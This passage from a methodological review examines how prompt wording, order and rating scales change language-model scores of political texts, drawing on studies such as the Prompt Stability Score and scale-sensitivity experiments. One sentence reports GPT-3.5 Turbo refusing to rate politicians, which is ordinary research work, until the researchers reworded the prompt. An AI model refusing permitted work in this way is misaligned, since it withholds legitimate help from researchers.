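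The experiment can't show how much the order matters, because each run had both a new order and new random draws, and O'Hagan and Schein did not report repeated runs of a single order. At a temperature of 0.2, the model rarely picks a different answer when one is clearly the most likely, as the table above illustrates. But a reply with 101 scores has many points where the draw could differ, and an early difference can affect all the scores after it. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to run several orders several times each.

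Order can also matter when each text has its own prompt. When O'Hagan and Schein scored senators' tweets, they included four fixed examples and the previous five tweets with their scores in each prompt. They did this to keep the scale steady, but it meant that a tweet's score could depend on which tweets came before it.

### Labels with more than one meaning

O'Hagan and Schein also tried other names for the two ends of the scale. "Liberal/conservative" gave almost the same scores as "left/right", but a single senator's scores often fell into several separate clusters when they used "libertarian/authoritarian" or "socialist/capitalist".

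O'Hagan and Schein took the clusters in the scores to mean that the prompt did not contain enough context to settle what the labels meant. "Authoritarian", for instance, could refer to state control of the economy or to a leader's attitude to courts and elections, and a politician could score near one end of the scale on one reading and near the opposite end on the other. When they used a longer prompt that informally explained the spectrum, the clusters often disappeared, as they illustrate with the scores for Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders.

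Averaging hides such clusters. If a politician scores −6 in half the runs and +6 in the other half, the average is 0, a score the model never gave. The standard deviation would be large, but it would be just as large for scores spread evenly across a wide range. Only a plot of the individual scores would show the two clusters.

Human coders also disagree more when instructions are unclear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated 14 political science papers with 13 language models, three trained coders and 165 crowd workers, all using the same codebooks. Clarifying an underspecified codebook reduced disagreement among people and among sufficiently capable models. In the disagreements that remained, models differed most from people, and from each other, on the texts that people also disagreed about. Some of a model's apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore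 come from ambiguity in the text or the concept being measured.

### When a reworded prompt asks a different question

A difference in scores between two wordings of a prompt is an error only if both ask the same question. "Where does this text stand between left and right?" and "How left-wing or right-wing is this text?" ask the same thing, so a large difference between their scores would be a measurement fault. Adding "on economic issues" changes the question, and a different score may be correct. The clarified "libertarian/authoritarian" prompt is an intermediate case, because the original question had several possible readings and the longer version specifies one of them.

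Replacing a word with a synonym can change the question in one country but not in another. "Left" and "liberal" are nearly interchangeable for US senators, but in much of Europe a liberal party is one that favours free markets. Researchers should therefore decide which versions of a prompt are equivalent before they look at the scores. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a version different only because its results are inconvenient.

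The same distinction applies to the role that a prompt gives the model. Benoit and colleagues began their prompt with "You are an expert social scientist with a PhD in political science," which doesn't change the question. Telling the model to answer as a conservative voter would change the question to how the text looks to such a voter. That is reasonable to study, but it would produce a different kind of position score.

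Benoit and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt had little effect. They gave the models three sample texts for each issue, one from the left, one from the centre and one from the right, with scores based on expert surveys. The correlations with the experts were essentially the same as without examples. On most issues, they were already so high that there was little room for improvement.

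In early tests, Benoit and colleagues had the manifestos translated into English before the models summarised them, and the correlations with the experts tended to be slightly lower than when the models worked from the original. Because this test varied the language of the manifestos, it doesn't show whether a prompt written in, say, Polish would produce the same scores as its English equivalent.

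A bigger change is to have the model explain its reasoning before it gives a score. O'Hagan and Schein tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 250 tweets by each senator. They averaged each senator's tweet scores and compared the average with the score the model gave the senator's name alone. The table shows the correlations among Republicans.

| Prompt | Correlation among Republicans |
|---|---|
| Score every tweet | 0.29 |
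| Score only the tweets that the model considers ideological | 0.00 |
| The same, with the reasoning written out first | 0.47 |

Across both parties, the correlations were high for all three prompts, reaching 0.94 for the last, so anyone who checked only the overall figure would have concluded that the choice of prompt hardly mattered. The figures in the table are rough because there were only 54 Republican senators, and the second prompt also changed which tweets counted. Still, a gap between 0.00 and 0.47 is too large to ignore in a study of differences among Republicans.

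Whether a model gives a score at all can depend on the prompt's wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo often refused to rate politicians until O'Hagan and Schein added sentences acknowledging that the task was subjective and saying that they would use the answers only for research.

Small changes to a prompt's wording or format can also change a model's answers. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which models chose between two outcomes of a moral dilemma. Relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the choices. Turning the instruction "Respond with one word only." into a question also changed some of them. Lin also cites studies in which extra spaces, different punctuation or a new order of examples changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. None of these results are political position scores, and 76 points is the largest difference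 found, not a typical one. But they show that people can't reliably tell which changes will affect a model's answers just by reading the prompt.

### The Prompt Stability Score

A researcher can measure this sensitivity before collecting human ratings. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends writing several paraphrases of the prompt, running them on a subset of the texts and measuring how well the results agree, using a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a standard procedure with free software.

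The Prompt Stability Score has two versions. The first measures run-to-run variation. The program submits the same prompt for the same texts 30 times and treats each run as if it were a separate human rater. It computes alpha across the runs, recalculating after each new run to show how soon the result settles, and also compares each run with the one before it.

The second version measures wording variation:

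1. The researcher writes a prompt, plus a separate instruction about the format of the answer that stays the same throughout.
2. PEGASUS, a model built for paraphrasing, rewrites the prompt ten times.
3. The scoring model applies every version of the prompt to the same texts, up to 500 of them.
4. The program treats each version as a rater and computes alpha.
5. It repeats the process at 25 temperature settings of PEGASUS, from 0.1 to 5.0. The scoring model's own temperature stays at 0.1.
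6. To estimate the uncertainty, it draws many random samples from the collected answers and computes alpha again for each sample.

PEGASUS stays close to the original prompt at low settings, but at high settings its paraphrases can drift from the intended meaning or become garbled. A fall in alpha is therefore more serious at low settings, because at high settings a paraphrase may be a different question, and the scores should then differ. The software lists every paraphrase so that researchers can remove any that changed the meaning. Barrie and colleagues ask researchers who do this to publish the edited list.

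An invented example shows how the score behaves. Three texts each receive a score from 1 to 10 under three wordings of a prompt.

| | Texts far apart: wordings 1, 2, 3 | Texts close together: wordings 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | 2, 2, 3 | 4, 4, 5 |
| Text B | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Text C | 8, 9, 8 | 6, 7, 6 |
| Observed disagreement | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Expected disagreement | 13.89 | 1.89 |
| Alpha | 0.97 | 0.76 |

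The observed disagreement is the same on both sides of the table because the wordings cause the same changes. The expected disagreement is much smaller when the texts are close together, so alpha falls from 0.97 to 0.76 even though the prompt is no more sensitive. Barrie and colleagues use 0.8 as a rough guide to good stability, not as a strict pass mark. The same prompt would be above 0.8 for one set of texts and below it for the other.

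Barrie and colleagues applied the procedure to twelve tasks based on six datasets, mostly with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two used British party manifestos. In one, the model labelled the text as left-wing or right-wing on economic issues, and in the other it scored the text from 1 to 10. The inputs averaged 94 tokens, so the model apparently received short passages rather than whole manifestos. The 1-to-10 scores were highly stable over the 30 repeated runs.

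Some of that stability comes from the statistic used to measure it. For the 1-to-10 scores, Barrie and colleagues used the version of alpha that squares the differences, so a change from 4 to 5 counts for little compared with the distance between a left-wing and a right-wing passage. With only two labels, every change counts as a complete disagreement, so the alpha values for the two manifesto tasks are not directly comparable. The low temperature of 0.1 also helps explain why most tasks were stable when the prompt stayed the same.

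Rewording the prompt made results less stable than repeating it did. On seven of the twelve tasks, stability fell quickly below 0.8 or fluctuated considerably, even when the paraphrases were fairly close to the original. These tasks included identifying a tweet's stance towards Donald Trump, judging the tone of news articles, and guessing a voter's choice from a profile without political information. The seven did not include the manifesto tasks or guessing whether a senator's tweet came from a Republican or a Democrat. According to Barrie and colleagues, stability tends to be highest when the text contains plenty of relevant information and the categories are clearly defined.

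A low stability score can have causes other than the prompt's wording. In two of the seven tasks, the model had to assign survey answers about the country's most important problem to numbered categories, and it often returned something other than a valid number. When Barrie and colleagues removed these replies, stability improved sharply. Removing invalid replies hardly helped with the voter profiles, which didn't contain enough information. Stability also depends on the model. On the left-or-right manifesto task, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was less stable than GPT-4o when the prompt was repeated, and its stability fell much faster when the prompt was reworded. GPT-4o mini was more stable than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the most fragile tasks, although the voter profiles were about as unstable with both models.

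The test is cheap because all the main analyses with GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 3.1 million answers, cost roughly $158, and a 2% sample costing about $3 was enough to show the basic pattern for most datasets. As with any measure of reliability, a high score shows only that the answers are consistent.

### Why nine wordings made little difference in one study

Benoit and colleagues tried nine wordings of their scoring prompt and concluded that such small changes were not critical for the manifestos they scored. The finding that choices reverse when "Case 1" becomes "(A)" comes from very different conditions, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

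The models had an easier task in the manifesto study. They scored a summary of several hundred words on one issue at a time, and the prompt defined each of the seven points on the scale. This made a new wording less likely to suggest a different interpretation. The parties were also far apart on most issues, so small changes in score had little effect on agreement, as in the invented example. Barrie and colleagues found much the same for manifestos with an older model and different prompts, which makes it more likely that the material explains the result.

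How much a score changes also depends on the outcome measured. When a model must choose between two options and gives them nearly equal probability, a slight change in those probabilities can reverse its answer. On a seven-point scale, the same change might only move a score from 4 to 5. If Benoit and colleagues judged the nine wordings by how well the scores correlated with expert surveys, as they did when they tested translation, they would have missed a wording that moved every party one point to the right, because a uniform shift doesn't change the correlation.

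Nine versions are also a small sample of the ways to phrase a question, and all of them were reasonable prompts for the same task. The 76-point figure, by contrast, comes from a search for large differences across many formats. Short tweets by members of a single party are close together in position and contain little information, so the manifesto result doesn't show that wording won't matter when a researcher ranks them.

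## How much scores change when the rating scale changes

Researchers have used many different scales for political positions. Le Mens and Gallego asked for scores from 0 to 100, Gara from −10 to +10, and Corti and Siraj from 0 to 5. To compare scores from different scales, a researcher first converts them to a common range from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest point) ÷ (highest point − lowest point)

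A 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a +1 on a scale from −5 to +5 both convert to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The conversion makes sense only if a model that answers 6 on the first scale would answer +1 on the second. Scale sensitivity is how much a model's converted scores differ between scales. Jo, Kim and Hee measured it in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* in October 2026.

### Sixteen scales that differ in three features

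Each scale had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Half included negative numbers, with zero in the middle, and half did not. Each range came in a continuous version, which let the model use decimals, and a version with whole numbers only, making 16 scales in total.

| Points | With negative numbers | Without negative numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 to +1 | 1 to 3 |
| 5 | −2 to +2 | 1 to 5 |
| 11 | −5 to +5 | 0 to 10 |
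| 21 | −10 to +10 | 0 to 20 |

Jo and colleagues had five 2026 models score the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from eight US news outlets, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. The models were GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash, each at its lowest reasoning setting. They scored every text twice on every scale, once with a short prompt and once with a detailed rubric.

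The prompts had no "NA" option. Their instructions were to use the midpoint if a sentence contained no evidence of a political leaning, or if the evidence was mixed or unclear.

To isolate the effect of each feature, Jo and colleagues compared only the 40 pairs of scales that differed in a single feature, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10 and whole numbers from −5 to +5.

### Two measures of scale sensitivity

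The first measure is how far scores move:

mean absolute shift = average of |rescaled score on scale A − rescaled score on scale B| over all texts

The second measure is how often a text ends up in a different category. Jo and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal thirds, which for political leaning stand for left, neutral and right:

share changing category = number of texts in a different third on scale B ÷ number of all texts

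Suppose a model gives a sentence a 6 on the scale from 0 to 10 and a +2 on the scale from −5 to +5. The rescaled scores are 0.6 and 0.7, so the shift is 0.1. The sentence also moves from neutral to right, because the boundary between those categories is at 0.67. A larger shift of 0.25, from 0.7 to 0.95, would leave the sentence on the right.

Neither measure records the direction of a change. A mean shift of 0.10 could result from every text moving a tenth of the scale to the right, or from half of them moving left and half moving right.

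### What Jo, Kim and Hee found

| Feature changed | Mean absolute shift | Texts changing category |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals or whole numbers | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Negative numbers or none | 0.085 | 20.3% |

These figures are averages over all three tasks, and the toxicity scores raise them considerably. Between 29% and 40% of the comments changed category, depending on the feature, compared with 8% to 10% of the film reviews. For political leaning, 13% to 15% of the 1,700 sentences changed category, or roughly 220 to 255 sentences.

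Scores for sentences that clearly express a political leaning may be less stable than this. The models put a large share of the sentences in the middle third of the scale, and an unpolitical sentence should get the midpoint on every scale, so its score wouldn't change. The share in the middle third ranged from 44% to 67% depending on the scale, so a researcher using the same sentences and models to estimate how much of the news is politically neutral could have answered "less than half" or "two thirds".

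The rubric made almost no difference to scale sensitivity, which for every feature was within 0.007 of its value with the short prompt. If models changed their scores because they were unsure what counted as left or right, clearer criteria should have reduced this sensitivity. The result suggests that the sensitivity arises when a model turns its judgement into a number. But the rubric described evidence only for the two ends and the middle of the scale, whereas the seven-point prompt used by Benoit and colleagues described every point.

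More reasoning made scores slightly less sensitive to changes in the rating scale. Jo and colleagues reran the three models with downloadable weights at higher reasoning settings. From the lowest setting to the highest, the mean shift fell by between 0.006 and 0.016, depending on the feature. However, for Qwen3.8 27B, the share of texts that changed category when the number of points changed rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

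### How much of the shift is rounding

Some of these shifts would occur even with a perfectly consistent rater, because scales with few points force rounding. On a continuous scale, the rater can record an exact opinion. A 3-point scale of whole numbers allows only 0, 0.5 and 1 after rescaling, so an opinion of 0.3 becomes 0.5. If the rater's opinions of the texts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rounding error on this scale ranges from 0 to 0.25 and averages 0.125. On a scale with *k* points, the average is 1 ÷ (4 × (*k* − 1)), which is 0.0125 for 21 points.

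Rounding to a 3-point scale can also move an opinion into a different category. An opinion of 0.3 is in the lowest third, but it rounds to 0.5, which is in the middle third. This happens to every opinion between 0.25 and 0.33 and between 0.67 and 0.75, which together make up a sixth of all opinions.

The table compares this imaginary rater with the models in the study when the format changes from continuous to whole numbers.

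| | 3 points | 21 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift, perfectly consistent rater | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
| Mean shift, models | 0.146 | 0.078 |
| Category changes, perfectly consistent rater | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| Category changes, models | 18–20% | 18–20% |

On the 3-point scale, rounding alone would make a perfectly consistent rater look almost as unstable as the models did. The 21-point result is much stronger evidence that the models are sensitive to the scale, because rounding could explain only about a sixth of the shift and a tenth of the category changes.

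The models may have changed their judgements on the 3-point scale by more than the difference between 0.146 and 0.125, because rounding hides some movements. If the imaginary rater placed every text 0.1 further to the right when using whole numbers, the mean shift would be 0.145 on the 3-point scale and 0.095 on the 21-point scale. A similar change in judgement could therefore have produced both of the models' results. The calculation is also a rough guide and not a minimum, because real scores are not evenly spread. Texts with opinions of exactly 0, 0.5 or 1, for example, would need no rounding.

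When the number of points on a whole-number scale changed, the models' scores shifted by 0.128 on average, while the imaginary rater's would shift by about 0.087. A consistent rater's scores wouldn't shift at all between continuous scales, because decimals can express the same position on any range. The models' scores still shifted by 0.068, and 14.9% of the texts changed category. This is probably the clearest sign in the study that the numbers on the scale affect the answer, although models also tend to give certain round numbers even when decimals are allowed.

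The labels explain some of the remaining difference among whole-number scales. The 3-point political scale used the labels "left", "neutral" and "right", and the 5-point scale added "far left" and "far right" at the ends. A model that follows the labels exactly would score a sentence that is left but not far left at 0 on the 3-point scale and at 0.25 on the 5-point scale, a shift of a quarter of the range caused only by the labels.

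### Run-to-run variation in the results

Jo and colleagues do not report any repeated runs on the same scale. They ran the three open models at a temperature of 1.0 and the two commercial models at their default settings, so the scores probably included some random variation. Any difference between two scales in their data therefore combines scale sensitivity with run-to-run variation.

In the earlier example of a model that answers 30, 35 or 40, two runs of the same prompt at a temperature of 1 would differ by 3.3 points on average, or 0.033 on the common range, even with no change of scale. The real models may have varied more or less, and only repeated runs could show how much.

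Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, had models rate texts for helpfulness, factual accuracy and other qualities. Each model gave five ratings on one scale at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers measured agreement among these separately from agreement between scales, which helps distinguish random variation from the effect of changing the scale. The models are now obsolete, but one result is relevant to how labels affect ratings. Ratings from 1 to 5 agreed better with ratings from 1 to 10 than with ratings on five verbal options from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree".

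Another approach is to set the temperature to zero, which removes most run-to-run variation. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of models that grade other models' answers to mathematics problems, coding tasks and open-ended questions. It tested 13 scales, with GPT-5-mini as the main grader. Compared with scores on a scale from 0 to 5, 14.2% moved by more than a tenth of the range, so scores change with the scale even when there is little randomness. Some of the scales were ones few researchers would choose, such as 0.74 to 1.48, which caused the most changes. Between the ordinary scales of 0 to 5 and 0 to 10, 5% of scores moved this far for one set of mathematics problems and 20% for a test of following instructions.

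Kim and colleagues also found large differences between models. When they replaced the 0–5 scale with the 0.74–1.48 scale, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than a tenth of the range, compared with 99.1% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Jo and colleagues, by contrast, found that the choice of model explained less than 3% of the variation in scale sensitivity. The two findings are compatible because Jo and colleagues compared five recent models and ordinary scales, so their result doesn't show that an old or very small model would do as well.

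### Agreement with human labels

A scale can also affect how accurate a model appears. Jo and colleagues compared the models' left, neutral and right categories with human labels using macro-F1, a measure of correct classification that weights each category equally and equals 1 for a perfect match. Macro-F1 for political leaning ranged from 0.34 to 0.65 across all models, prompts and scales. With the same model and prompt, it differed by 0.09 to 0.23 between the best and worst scales. Reporting only the best of several scales could make a model look considerably more accurate than it is.

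On whole-number scales, the average fell from 0.58 with 3 points to 0.48 with 21. This doesn't mean that coarse scales are more valid, because the human labels describe whether the whole news outlet is left, centre or right, and an outlet on the left publishes many neutral sentences. The cut-offs may also favour the short scale. If a sentence leans slightly left, a model with only three options may well choose "left", whereas on the 21-point scale it could answer −2, which is converted to 0.4 and counts as neutral.

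The rubric lowered average agreement with the political labels from 0.56 to 0.51. Because the labels describe outlets, this is only weak evidence that the rubric made the scores worse.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had better human data, although none of it concerned political positions. Twelve graduate students and six models rated the same 150 items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement between the average person and the average model was 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840 respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale works best, but the evidence is thin, because changing only the temperature moved one model's agreement on the 0–10 scale between 0.694 and 0.753, a range wider than the gap between the best and worst scales.

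Their larger test of the models alone is more informative. Each model scored thousands of items on all three scales, and could use decimals on each. Agreement between a model's scores on the three scales averaged 0.96 for moral choices and 0.95 for toxicity, but 0.74 for the quality of open-ended answers. None of the three scales had negative numbers, which had the largest effect on toxicity scores in the study by Jo and colleagues. This may explain why agreement on toxicity was high here, while Jo and colleagues found toxicity to be the least stable task.

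### What negative numbers do to people and models

People answer survey questions differently when the scale includes negative numbers. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reported a survey that asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life. Everyone used an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", numbered from 0 to 10 for half of them and from −5 to +5 for the other half. On the 0 to 10 scale, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5, but only 13% chose the equivalent numbers, −5 to 0, on the other scale. The average was 6.4 on the 0 to 10 scale and 7.3 on the −5 to +5 scale after conversion to 0 to 10.

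Schwarz and colleagues think that people use the numbers to work out what the labels mean, reading 0 as an absence of success and −5 as outright failure. In a small follow-up experiment, students saw someone's rating of satisfaction with their own health and guessed how often that person had seen a doctor in the past month. They guessed 2.2 visits if the rating was −4 on a scale from −5 to +5, but only one if it was the equivalent 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The students were judging someone else, so reluctance to give oneself a negative score can't explain the difference.

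Models show a similar pattern on some tasks. The models tested by Jo and colleagues put 47% to 52% of comments in the most toxic third of the scale on continuous scales with negative numbers, compared with 12% to 22% on continuous scales without negative numbers. The models seem to have treated zero as "not toxic" and made little use of the negative half. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's average grade on three sets of open-ended answers was four to seven points out of 100 higher on a scale from −5 to +5 than on a scale from 0 to 10. On the other five sets, which mostly had answers that could be checked, the averages differed by less than two points.

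Toxicity and success both run from none to a lot, whereas left and right are opposites with a neutral point between them. Schwarz and colleagues recommend negative numbers for dimensions with two opposing ends, and give the liberal and conservative sides of policy questions as an example. By their reasoning, a scale from −5 to +5 suits political positions and should cause less confusion than it does for toxicity. This fits the results of Jo and colleagues, where adding negative numbers affected political leaning scores about as much as changing the other two features.

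However, the two kinds of scale can give different answers even when their end labels are opposites. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) analysed a survey that asked more than 3,000 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain to rate the effects of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". This time, negative numbers lowered the averages. For the effects on people in the world, 82% chose a number below the midpoint on the scale from −5 to +5, compared with 71% on the scale from 0 to 10. Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that the minus signs may have prompted harsher answers because many people already see climate change as a serious threat. An earlier experiment they cite also used opposing labels but found the same upward shift as in 1991, so the labels alone can't explain the reversal.

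Renumbering a scale can change people's answers even when neither version uses negative numbers. Bottoni and Aizpurua cite a Pew Research Center experiment in which people placed themselves on a seven-point left-right scale. When the numbers ran from 1 to 7 instead of 0 to 6, fewer people chose the midpoint and more chose the lower end. A researcher can't correct for a different scale by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the question.

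### When the order survives a change of scale

A ranking based on average scores can be much more stable than the individual scores. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the answers of eight models on six of their scales. On a set of 500 difficult user requests, the average grade was 9.8 points out of 100 lower on the scale from 0.74 to 1.48 than on the scale from 0 to 5. But the eight models ranked in the same order on all six scales, and the same was true for 500 mathematics problems.

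A party's average score across many sentences may be similarly robust to a change in the rating scale if the parties are far apart. A study that ranks single sentences, or counts how many are left, neutral or right, lacks this protection.

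## Why language models use number scales poorly

When a language model scores a speech at 70, the software has drawn the token "70" using the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. Those probabilities depend on the speech, but also on things such as how often people write "70" and which numbers usually follow a request for a rating. Nothing in this process ensures that the step from 60 to 70 covers the same political distance as the step from 70 to 80.

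### How models split numbers into tokens

Some models write a number in one step and others write it digit by digit. As *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) illustrates, Llama 3 has a single token for "147", but Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B write 1, 4 and 7 separately. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models also write numbers one digit at a time, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number with up to three digits.

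A model that writes a two-digit score one digit at a time chooses the tens digit first. Suppose it gives "6" a probability of 0.55 as the first digit and "7" 0.45. After "6", the next digit is "5" (0.6) or "8" (0.4), and after "7", it is "0" (0.9) or "2" (0.1).

| Complete score | Probability |
|---|---|
| 65 | 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 |
| 68 | 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 |
| 70 | 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 |
| 72 | 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 |

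At a temperature of zero, the software picks "6" and then "5", so the score is 65, even though 70 is the most likely complete number. A model with the same probabilities but one token per number would answer 70. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by using a scale from 1 to 9, on which every score is a single digit.

Models also favour some digits over others. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that open models wrote small digits, especially 1, too often on its benchmark. If the same bias affected ratings, it would distort a score out of 100 far more in the first digit than in the second.

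### Round numbers and heaping

Round numbers are common in the text that models learn from. Licht and colleagues point out that in Dolma, a public collection of training text, "25 percent" appears roughly five million times and "24 percent" only about one million times. A model trained to predict such text will tend to write 25 unless something in the prompt makes 24 clearly more likely. People also round when they rate things, so many of the ratings in the training text were probably already round.

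Even recent models have a strong tendency to give round numbers. *One Size Fits None* (2026) examined the percentages that models recommended for parts of an investment portfolio. Without web search, between 89% and 100% of these were multiples of five, depending on the model, compared with the 20% that an even spread would produce. Web search reduced the share to between 63% and 69% for the GPT-5.4 models, so the tendency depends partly on what else is in the prompt.

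Frequency in the training text can't be the whole explanation, because the preference for multiples of ten reverses when the task changes. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed the exact probability that open models give each integer when asked for a random one. Before instruction tuning, the probability of a multiple of ten was about what a uniform random choice would produce. After tuning, it was at most 12% of that. Some commercial models also disfavor multiples of ten. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that these numbers had a win rate of 37% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini.

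Instruction tuning may teach a model which numbers suit which requests, such as 70 for an estimate and 17 for a random number, but this is a guess. Closely related models can prefer different numbers. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked models for a number between 1 and 30. Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.79, while Qwen3-8B was split between 15 (0.53) and 17 (0.47). They do not establish how training produces such preferences.

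Language models prefer certain numbers, which causes heaping in their scores, where a few numbers occur very often and their neighbours hardly at all. On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of five or ten. Heaping also occurs on short scales. When Licht and colleagues had five open models rate US political texts from 1 to 9, Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign adverts either a 1 or an 8 for negativity.

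The five models also produced differently shaped score distributions for the same texts. When survey answers were scored for fear of immigration, the human benchmark had two peaks, symmetric around the middle of the scale, which no model reproduced. The Qwen 2.5 models' scores were lopsided, especially the smallest model's, and the two Llama models' scores had two peaks without the symmetry. Agreement between models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was often moderate at best, even within one model family. A researcher who plotted the scores to check for polarised opinion would have got an answer that depended on the model.

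Those models date from 2024, but heaping still occurs in newer ones. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded essays from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half points. It gave each of the 15 answers used to compare graders either 3.5 or 7.5. Its average over all 150 grades was 5.03, though it hardly ever gave a grade near 5. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 models gave most solutions to research-level mathematics problems close to 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS models spread their scores over much of the range.

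A language model may keep favouring certain numbers even when a change of scale alters what they mean. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini gave 5 out of 5 to 79% of the answers it graded. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58% of cases, which is only 80% of the way up the scale. Telling the model to give an excellent answer the stated maximum reduced the share of scores that moved by more than a tenth of the range from 65% to 3% for one set of mathematics questions. For a set of difficult user requests, where quality is more a matter of judgement, the share fell only from 97% to 72%. Political texts are probably more like the user requests, since readers can disagree about what deserves the top score.

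### What heaping costs

If a model rounds every position to the nearest ten, it scores a text at 67 as 70, an error of three points. If these errors are spread evenly between −5 and +5, their standard deviation is 10 ÷ √12, or about 2.9 points.

Whether a rounding error of 2.9 points matters depends on how far apart the texts are. If positions across a whole parliament follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, the rounded scores still correlate with the exact ones at 0.99. But if a researcher studies one party whose members average 70, with a standard deviation of 5, about two thirds of them are between 65 and 75 and receive the same score. Rounding alone then lowers the correlation to 0.86.

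The loss can also be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A score on a scale from 0 to 100 can take 101 values, so it carries at most log₂(101), or about 6.7 bits. If the model uses only ten values, the maximum is 3.3 bits, and if it uses only two, the maximum is 1 bit. The actual figures are usually lower because a model rarely uses these values equally often.

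This makes rounding to tens look worse than it is, because no rater can place a text precisely enough to use all 6.7 bits. If scores and true positions both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.9, a score carries only about 1.2 bits of information about the position. Ten values are enough to convey that, but two can convey at most 1 bit. Rounding to tens is therefore a minor problem in a study of a whole parliament, while a pattern like Llama's 1s and 8s is a serious one. Llama's pattern also differs from ordinary rounding, because the score for a text in the middle of the scale has to shift several points to reach the nearest favoured number.

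### Why order can survive when distances lose their meaning

Any rule that gives higher positions higher scores preserves their order, even if it spaces the scores unevenly. In this invented example, the model tends to give scores near the two ends of the scale.

| | Benchmark | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Party A | 20 | 10 |
| Party B | 45 | 20 |
| Party C | 55 | 80 |
| Party D | 80 | 90 |

The rank correlation is 1.00 and the Pearson correlation is 0.89, but the gap between the two centre parties, B and C, has grown from 10 points to 60. A researcher could safely use these scores to tell which party is further right, but not whether B and C are close enough to form a coalition. Heaping also limits ranking, because two texts with the same score cannot be ranked against each other.

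Two models tested by Licht and colleagues ranked adverts by negativity about equally well, but Llama-3.3-70B's scores were further from the human benchmark than Qwen-2.5-72B's. The rank correlation with the benchmark was 0.89 for Llama and 0.91 for Qwen. On a common range from 0 to 1, Llama's root mean squared error was 0.29 and Qwen's was 0.13. These scores were already averages over each model's answer probabilities, which can reduce heaping, but Llama assigned such high probability to the numbers it used most that averaging hardly changed its scores.

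Models can get the overall level of scores wrong, as well as the spacing between them. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared ratings from 33 combinations of model and prompt with ratings from workers, who judged AI-written responses to tasks from their own occupations. On the nine-point scale, 7 meant that a response was good enough to use without edits. All 33 combinations ordered the responses better than chance, but not by a wide margin, and 29 scored them lower on average than the workers did. Claude Opus 4.7 scored them 3.23 points lower and rated 3% as good enough, compared with 61% for the workers.

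Opus and one model that the researchers had trained on the workers' ratings were equally good at ordering the responses, but their average scores were 4.4 points apart, a difference that a test of ordering alone would have missed. Each response had only one human rating, so the study can't establish whether the workers were too generous or Opus too harsh. The data are not political, but a similar gap could change a count of "far-right" speeches, defined as those scoring above 80.

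### Severity and under-scoring

People who grade essays differ in strictness, and psychologists have long had methods for measuring this. One is Rasch measurement, which separates what the rated text, the question and the rater each contribute to a rating. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to language models with this formula:

ln(chance of a rating ÷ chance of the rating one step lower) = text's position − question's difficulty − rater's severity − height of the step

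If all factors except severity cancel out, a rater with a severity of 0 gives the higher of the two ratings half the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 does so 27% of the time. Once many raters have judged the same texts, the researcher can estimate each rater's severity separately from the texts' positions.

Sachdeva and Boudol compared language models with people who had rated social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. All nine models in the main comparison had a lower threshold than the median person for calling a comment hateful. Across 33 models, this threshold rose with general ability (a correlation of 0.52), so the more capable models were closer to the typical person.

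A single correction for each model wouldn't remove these differences, because they depended on the question. The models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity predicted, but they were usually less likely to rate a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence. A scale that Sachdeva and Boudol built from the models' ratings alone ordered the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but it spaced the most severe questions further apart.

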